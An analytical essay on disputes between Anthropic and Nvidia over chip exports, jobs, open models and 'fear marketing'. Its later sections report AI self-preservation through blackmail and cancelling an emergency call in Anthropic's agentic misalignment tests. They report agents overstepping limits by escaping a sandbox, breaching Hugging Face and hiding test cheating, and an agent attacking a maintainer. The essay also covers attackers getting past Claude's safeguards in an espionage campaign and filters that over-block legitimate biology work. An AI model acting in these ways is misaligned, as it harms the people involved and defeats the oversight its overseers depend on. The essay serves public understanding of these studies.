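America has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, Amodei argued in an essay that these export controls mattered more than ever. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) supported the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, and called for a stricter version. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict controls, and most other countries could buy limited amounts.

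Anthropic argued that chips improve so quickly that a country cut off from new ones falls further behind every year. It estimated that by 2027 training AI on older chips could cost ten times as much. It also wanted to close a loophole that let a buyer in a middle-tier country order the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. A smuggler could use it to place several orders just under the limit.

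Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest.

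Both smuggling stories were true. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies*, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 who had 70 high-end display cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. Officers also caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors under a fake belly. But these cases were poor evidence for Anthropic's argument. The Intel chips were general-purpose processors, which nobody uses in bulk to train frontier models, and 70 display cards would be of little use to a lab.

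The serious leak was through data centres abroad, where Chinese customers could use the chips remotely without anyone smuggling them into China. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. The newsletter writer Josiah Waters (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, contrasted this with the New York Times' reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed reportedly put nearly $2 billion of them in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that served Chinese customers.

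The controls at the time covered chip shipments more than remote use, so renting wasn't necessarily illegal. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed for possible smuggling. Huang resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. The reported affairs have no bearing on whether his arguments for selling to China were sound.

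Researchers also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which America has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Researchers can't tell from the patterns whether the chips were smuggled or rented. Still, Anthropic was much closer to the truth about diversion than Huang was. But the finding also weakens Anthropic's larger argument, because leaky controls do less to hold China back.

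### Huang's case for selling

Huang thought the controls would help Chinese chipmakers. He warned in 2025 that Nvidia's absence would not stop demand and that its Chinese rival Huawei was already stepping in. He argued that America keeps its influence over AI if the world's developers build on American chips. He still held this view in an interview recorded shortly before his resignation. "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind," he said of the restrictions, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*.

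He also had a lot of money at stake. Customers with headquarters in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to July 2026, about 8% of its revenue. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) gives the cost of one earlier restriction, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes what Huang's lobbying later won. The main decisions were these:

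| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US restricts the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules. Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge |
| July 2025 | US officials assure Nvidia that it will get licences to sell the H20 again |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins case-by-case reviews, and caps shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use |
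| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China |

A week after the January change, Amodei told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the policy was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). According to Dataconomy, he reasoned that whoever controls enough chips may soon have something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". If he is right, the chips are a matter of national security. But he could have made that point without comparing them to nuclear weapons for North Korea, since nuclear weapons have only one use. Companies use H200s for everything from chatbots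 to drug research, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

*Nvidia Aktie und China* (2026), which summarises figures from a House committee, reports that the Commerce Department licensed exports of 879,000 chips to China from December to May, including some made by Nvidia's rival AMD. More than 30% of them were for companies the Pentagon lists as suspected of links to China's military. But a Commerce official told the committee in July that "very few" had actually shipped. Beijing was restricting imports to push its technology companies towards domestic processors, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The low initial shipments were awkward for Amodei, who had warned about filling China's data centres with American chips, and Beijing's policy was awkward for Huang, who had argued that sales would keep China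 on American technology.

The November rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Anthropic lost the regulation it had defended, but the new rule tightened controls on overseas data centres, which was much of what Anthropic had wanted from the old one.

### Copying instead of buying

Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude's outputs to build a competitor. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.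 One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

If the official is right, chip controls matter less than Anthropic has claimed, because a lab that copies needs less computing power than one that works everything out for itself. Such a lab would still need many chips to serve its customers. The agencies' accusation may be true, but it also suits Anthropic, which would like Washington to protect its models from copying.

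### What the controls are worth to Anthropic

Export controls on chips help Anthropic by weakening its Chinese competitors. Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A rival that can't get good chips will find it harder to sell good models cheaply. Controls may also leave more chips for Anthropic. Nvidia has a backlog of orders for its best products, so any manufacturing capacity it doesn't use for China can serve American customers.

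Anthropic is attacking Nvidia, a company it depends on. It has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two small cloud providers, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It will also spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX that runs on Nvidia chips (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). Together, that is nearly as much as its commitments to Google and Amazon. Those two companies design their own AI chips, which gives Anthropic some protection if its relationship with Nvidia worsens.

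Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $10 billion, part of a joint plan with Microsoft worth up to $15 billion. Amodei made his North Korea remark two months later, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that it is unusual to rebuke one's own investor. The remark doesn't seem to have deterred Nvidia from investing more. When Anthropic listed its shares a year later, Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion more at the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings*. At $83 a share, that would be about 120 million shares, worth $14.6 billion by the close on 3 December.

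Nvidia had good reason to overlook the insults, because Anthropic spends much of what it raises on computing, and a lot of that money goes to Nvidia. This also made Amodei's attacks less risky than they looked, since Nvidia would mostly hurt itself by cutting off one of its largest users over a speech in Davos.

Export controls have hurt Anthropic directly, in a way it presumably didn't foresee. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the order (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Because the diffusion rule had covered the trained parameters of AI models as well as chips, Anthropic had already supported, in principle, the government's power to control exports of products like its own.

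### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. This forecast is often misreported. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), for example, gave it as half of all white-collar jobs. In a firm with 100 office workers, 20 of them entry-level, Amodei's forecast would mean losing ten jobs, compared with fifty in Lichtenberg's version.

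Huang replied at a technology conference in Paris that June, telling reporters, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." He accepted that AI would change everybody's job and remove some, but argued that companies that become more productive usually hire more people. That has been true of most earlier technologies, but it depends on companies having new work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines, and Amodei doubts that will continue.

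In May 2026 Fortune reported Huang's view that some chief executives have a "God complex" about an AI apocalypse, and that their warnings can create shortages of critical workers. The worry makes sense. If students avoid a profession because a famous executive wrongly predicted that AI would take it over, there will be too few people to do the work. But a wrong forecast in the other direction would also hurt students, who could train for five years to enter a profession that then disappears.

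The evidence so far is mixed. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. This matches the pattern Amodei forecast, on a much smaller scale. But in October the Budget Lab at Yale found that the overall mix of American jobs had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT came out.

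In March 2026, Anthropic's own economists similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. AI may be only part of the reason for any such decline, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that gave its chief executive so little support.

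These studies can't settle the dispute, because Amodei's five years run until 2030 and the models of late 2026 can do far more than the ones that produced the data. He also predicted only what "could" happen, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. He left himself more open to being wrong in a July 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, when he gave a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years and said that everything he was saying would then seem "totally silly" (The Singju Post), though models have kept improving so far.

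Amodei and Huang both make money if people believe AI can do a great deal of work. Anthropic's prospectus effectively puts its potential market at $40 trillion, an estimate of the value of all knowledge work worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. An investor who took Amodei's warning about jobs literally might well buy the shares. Huang also needs investors to believe in AI, because he needs customers for his chips. But the two men's interests differ over how the public reacts. Alarm about jobs could lead to taxes and restrictions that reduce demand for chips, and Huang's version is less likely to cause that alarm.

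But those taxes would hit Anthropic too, and Amodei suggested one himself. He told Axios that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution, and conceded that this was not in his economic interest. The tax would have come to about $490 million on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The proposal costs Anthropic nothing until Congress takes it up, and the prospectus now lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to the business. Still, Amodei would have had no need to propose a tax on his product if he were only advertising it.

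### "Only Anthropic"

In Paris, Huang also said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open, where others can check their work. When Kantrowitz put a version of Huang's claim about him to Amodei in July, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said he had never claimed anything like it, and that Anthropic publishes its safety policies and research so that competitors will copy them.

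Amodei is not known to have said what Huang attributed to him. Anthropic told Fortune that he had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and Nvidia replied without quoting him saying so. But "lie" is too strong if Huang was describing what he took Amodei's position to imply. By Jacob Coxon's account, his colleagues at Anthropic didn't trust anyone else to win the race. That is different from wanting to be the only company, but it is close enough to explain where Huang got the idea.

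Nvidia answered Amodei with a different charge, that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. The dispute was over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Meta, made the same accusation when Anthropic reported a cyberattack that November. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued since 2023 that governments should put no barriers in the way of open models, and that executives who asked for rules wanted a protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in companies that make open models, including the French lab Mistral.

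Amodei calls openness a "red herring" and gave Kantrowitz three reasons. Programmers can read ordinary open-source software and see how it works, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. Many people can each improve a piece of open-source software, but he thought this worked much less well for models. Running a large model is expensive even if the download is free, so customers still have to pay somebody to host it. He said that when a competitor releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Claude at the things that matter.

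He was right about hosting, but he underestimated what people can do with the parameters. Companies adapt open models to their own data without asking the developer, and researchers can study the models' internal workings. Customers can also switch hosts if theirs raises its prices, whereas Claude customers can't escape Anthropic's terms by switching hosts.

Market data since then partly supports both sides. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending on the platform, as Amodei would predict if customers pay for the best model and use free ones for the rest.

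Amodei's argument was about competition, and it leaves out the main safety objection to open models. A developer can't withdraw parameters that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. Amodei's fear of bioweapons gives him a reason to treat openness as very important, so it is odd that he argued it hardly matters.

Nvidia's charge that Anthropic is trying to regulate open models out of existence is unfair, because Anthropic has not asked lawmakers to ban them. The laws it has supported apply by size and treat open and closed developers alike. They could still burden open developers more in practice, particularly if governments gain the power to block models, because a company can switch off a closed model after release but must fix any problems in an open one beforehand. That burden is worth debating, but it falls far short of eliminating open models. Nvidia also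 has a commercial reason to favor open models, since everyone who runs one needs chips, and thousands of small customers have less bargaining power than a few giants that can design their own.

### Chinese customers and Gulf money

Anthropic's best claim to have given up business for a principle is a rule it adopted in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China, but some Chinese groups were using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or other barred countries, wherever it operates. The company argued that authoritarian governments can force such firms to share data and help their intelligence services.

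An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the expanded restrictions on Chinese entities would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (CNA, *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*). Amodei later said "several hundred million" (NDTV, *Anthropic blocks AI model Claude access*). In July he had put annual revenue at around $4.5 billion, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4% to 7% of sales, a real sacrifice for a company that was losing money. He said in October that no other frontier company had done the same (Anthropic).

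Anthropic stood to gain from the ban too. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the company also worried about Chinese firms using Claude to speed up their own AI through distillation. The ban therefore protected its technology and pleased the China hawks in Congress. A lawyer who works on AI in China told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, since the companies concerned were already turning to Chinese models. Still, no law required the ban, and Anthropic gave up assured revenue for benefits it could not count on.

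Anthropic behaved differently when Gulf investors offered capital. It had ruled out Saudi money in 2024, but in a memo that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the region. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier without it would be substantially harder. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the funding round that Anthropic announced in September, the same week it banned Chinese-owned customers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, helped lead another round in February 2026.

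Amodei wanted the Gulf states as purely financial investors with no say in the company. That distinction has some force, because a shareholder without influence gets money, whereas a customer gets the use of Claude and a government with enough chips can build its own AI. But selling shares to an authoritarian state still makes that state richer if the company succeeds, and Amodei did not deny this. Anthropic gave up a few percent of its revenue by turning down Chinese customers, but it was unwilling to turn down Gulf money when doing so might have meant losing its place at the frontier.

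A comparable sacrifice by Nvidia is harder to find. Its $4.5 billion charge in 2025 doesn't count, because it resulted from a restriction that the government imposed and Nvidia fought. Nvidia came closest in November 2026, when it stopped shipping chips that it was licensed to sell to China. Those sales had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, and it did so five days after Huang resigned, while both parties in Congress were demanding tighter controls.

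Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the chips to China probably cost it little. A Georgetown University researcher said China had largely refused to accept them even before the shipments stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the separate rule on foreign data centres wouldn't reduce Nvidia's revenue either, because so many other customers were waiting. With that much demand, Nvidia gives up very little by refusing a buyer, so turning down Chinese orders would be better evidence of its principles in a year when it had chips to spare.

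## "Fear marketing": the reception of Anthropic's risk reports

Fear marketing is the charge that a company publicises dangers to make its product look powerful or to win favourable rules. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", he meant that it frightened people to get laws passed. Other critics think it frightens people to sell Claude, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

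People who make the charge can mean quite different things:

- Anthropic's finding is false. To show this, a critic could repeat a test and get a different result, or discover that an attack never happened.
- The finding is true, but Anthropic staged or overstated it. The evidence for this would be in how researchers designed the test and how the company described the result.
- The finding is true and Anthropic stated it fairly, but published it for gain. This needs evidence about motive, or at least evidence that publishing paid.

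A profitable warning can still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms like to talk about house fires, and houses do burn down.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document about how the model had behaved in tests. Most of the attention went to a simulation in which the model had tried to blackmail a supervisor who was about to shut it down. A month later the company published the full study, *Agentic misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers.

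The researchers had each model play "Alex", an agent that reads and sends emails at an invented company. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite goal. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it tried to use the affair to stop the replacement. They then removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement. The table gives the rates for seven of the models.

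| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model attempted blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

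The press emphasized the highest figure, as in Fortune's headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The legal scholar Peter Salib based the title of his commentary, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), on a more extreme scenario, in which the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the emergency call. Most of the models the researchers counted cancelled the call in at least some runs, though Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived".

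Critics said much the same about the whole study. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called it "deeply, offensively unserious work", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The objection is that the set-up invites blackmail, and much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own account. The researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, implying that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody who could overrule Kyle was reachable. They also conceded a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model shown an affair and a shutdown side by side takes the affair as something it is supposed to use.

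Anthropic said in its defence that it wanted to know whether the behaviour was possible, and that it had seen no such case in real use. A car crash test is similar, since it shows what happens to passengers in a collision but not how often collisions happen. On that reading, the 96% figure does not predict how often the behaviour would occur in practice. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger also engaged seriously with nostalgebraist's criticism.

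Another of Anthropic's own experiments shows how easily the blackmail rate changes. The researchers ran the scenario 500 times with an added note asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 where it wrote that it was in a test. That is about 80 attempts in 431 runs, or 19%, far below the rate of at least 86% without the note. Anthropic emphasised the gap between 55.1% and 6.5%, which suggests that artificial tests might underestimate the danger. That may be right, though the company admitted that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what drives its behaviour.

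The finding isn't false, and anyone could rerun the tests with the code Anthropic released. The charge of overstatement is stronger. Anthropic disclosed the caveats, but it also wrote that Claude's plan "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". That is true only in the sense that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, since researchers had tuned the prompts to produce the behaviour.

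Later work by others supports the general finding more than the percentages. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic sometimes acted covertly against their instructions in contrived tests. OpenAI had no reason to help Anthropic advertise. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers, and also pointed to a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software had rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is one incident, but it is close to what the critics had called unrealistic.

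### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. It had noticed the activity in mid-September. According to SecureWorld (2025), the company said that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, that the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that it had "high confidence" a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

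Anthropic's full report was less dramatic than the headline figures. The hackers succeeded against only a few of their targets. Claude often overstated its results to the hackers and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work.

The 80–90% figure refers only to the hands-on work, most of which is also done by software in many ordinary attacks. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions, perhaps four to six per campaign. Anthropic did not estimate how much more damage the hackers did with Claude than they could have done without it, which would be a more useful number. The company also had to correct its post the next day, changing its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

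Security researchers, including the British specialist Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Reports of this kind usually include these technical traces, such as internet addresses, so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Without them, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened and who did it.

After Senator Chris Murphy shared the news and demanded urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. He offered no evidence that the attack hadn't happened, and Meta's own models were open-weight. The report is weak evidence for restricting open models, since the hackers used a closed one and got past its safeguards. But Anthropic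 could detect them and ban their accounts, which a developer can't do once people run a model on their own machines.

Anthropic said it had published the case to help others defend themselves. It had also notified victims and worked with the authorities, so leaving the technical traces out of a public document doesn't prove there weren't any. Anthropic argued that it kept building such models because the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence, which may well be true and is also a reason to buy Claude.

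The campaign has looked less exceptional since Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covered 37 groups with code names of the same type. This evidence still comes from the company itself, and it doesn't address Beaumont's objection. The claim that hackers could use AI this way became much easier to believe the following spring, for other reasons.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a group of companies and organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

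Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a standard test of hacking skill, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos could turn 72.4% of the flaws it identified into working attacks.

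Sceptics had a good precedent. In 2019, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked there, OpenAI held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous to release, and GPT-2 proved harmless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing". AISLE, a firm that sells its own AI security tools, gave small open-weight models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and the models often spotted the flaws. This shows that recognising a flaw doesn't take a model like Mythos, but AISLE had already narrowed the search, and much of the difficulty is in finding the few lines that matter among millions.

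Other outsiders believed the claim. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Mowshowitz admitted in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word for it, but he gave reasons: the company had publicly identified many bugs, the largest technology firms had agreed to cooperate, and a bluff would quickly have backfired.

He was right that a bluff would have been hard to sustain. A software flaw is much easier to verify than a prediction about superintelligence, because the people who maintain the software can check whether the flaw exists. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That count is Anthropic's own, but the partners included Google and Microsoft, competitors that could have contradicted it.

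The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos within days of the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result shows that Anthropic hadn't made up the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but because nobody was defending the simulated network, it doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

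The charge that Anthropic published for gain fits Mythos better than the other two cases, because the model's danger was also its main attraction as a product. On the day of the announcement, Amazon's cloud business advertised the model as Anthropic's "most advanced AI model to date" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) notes that Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits. The credits paid for security work and introduced some of the world's richest customers to the model.

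The length of the restriction counts against the charge of fear marketing, since a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the danger and started selling two weeks later. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had models of this class in February and didn't make them generally available until June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

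### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had suffered an AI-led attack unlike anything it had handled before. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models had been trying to cheat. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

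Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

It is very hard to believe that OpenAI staged this. The victim was another company, Hugging Face, which reported the attack first. OpenAI only realised that its test was connected to the breach when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier in July, OpenAI had also found its agents misusing the same systems. It thought it had solved the problem and resumed training, but they started again two days later. A company is unlikely to choose that story as an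 advertisement. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident as an example, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

The breach is better evidence than the blackmail tests that models will break rules to reach a goal, since nobody had arranged for them to attack a real company. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and their assigned task was hacking. The breach therefore shows less about how a model would behave in a very different role, such as an office assistant that answers emails.

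Some sceptics were not persuaded by the scarier interpretations. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* found little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition and objected to describing them in human terms. It still accepted that they had violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. Security teams have to deal with such behaviour whether or not it is intentional.

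On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents of its own, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, and in September it added a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration mistake. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

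Anthropic's first reaction to these four incidents was the opposite of fear marketing. A company that always wanted its models to sound frightening would have emphasized the danger, but Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this description, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

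### METR's reviews

About twice a year, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found these reports too confident. If Anthropic habitually exaggerated danger, independent reviewers should find them too pessimistic instead.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the low-risk conclusion but wrote that the report did not adequately support it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

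METR reviewed that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out parts of it, but did neither.

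A second review followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

These reviews are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates every danger. They don't refute the subtler charge that it makes AI in general sound terrifying and its own current models sound safe. Both messages would be good for business. The letter to Congress fits this pattern, but the blackmail study doesn't, because Claude Opus 4 tied for the worst score.

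How much the reviews prove also depends on METR's independence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argued that METR can't be a real check because of its ties to effective altruism. METR did split off from a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who was later one of Anthropic's trustees. The Blaze worried that these connections would make METR lenient, but METR has now told Anthropic three times that its reassurances were too strong or its evidence too weak.

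A better objection is that METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build them. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

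That report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. "Our AI is improving twice as fast" would alarm safety researchers and please investors, so it was nearly ideal material for fear marketing. McCandlish, however, said publicly that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", which would be a cautious statement for someone trying to excite the market.

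### Does fear sell?

Nobody has published data showing whether a frightening report brings Anthropic more customers than it drives away. The indirect evidence varies with the danger the report describes.

Reports that a model is powerful probably do help Anthropic's sales. A bank that reads about Mythos learns that it needs better security and that Anthropic has a tool for the job. Reports that a model is unreliable are harder to explain as marketing, because a company would not normally confirm its customers' doubts. In the blackmail study, Anthropic advised caution about using AI agents with little supervision and access to sensitive information, although agents are a large part of what it sells. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reported this advice alongside the publication's own finding that companies were still hesitant about agents.

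The safeguards that go with the warnings also have drawbacks for Anthropic. Amodei told Calvin that the company's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this to win customers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but scientists can easily check whether Claude refuses their questions.

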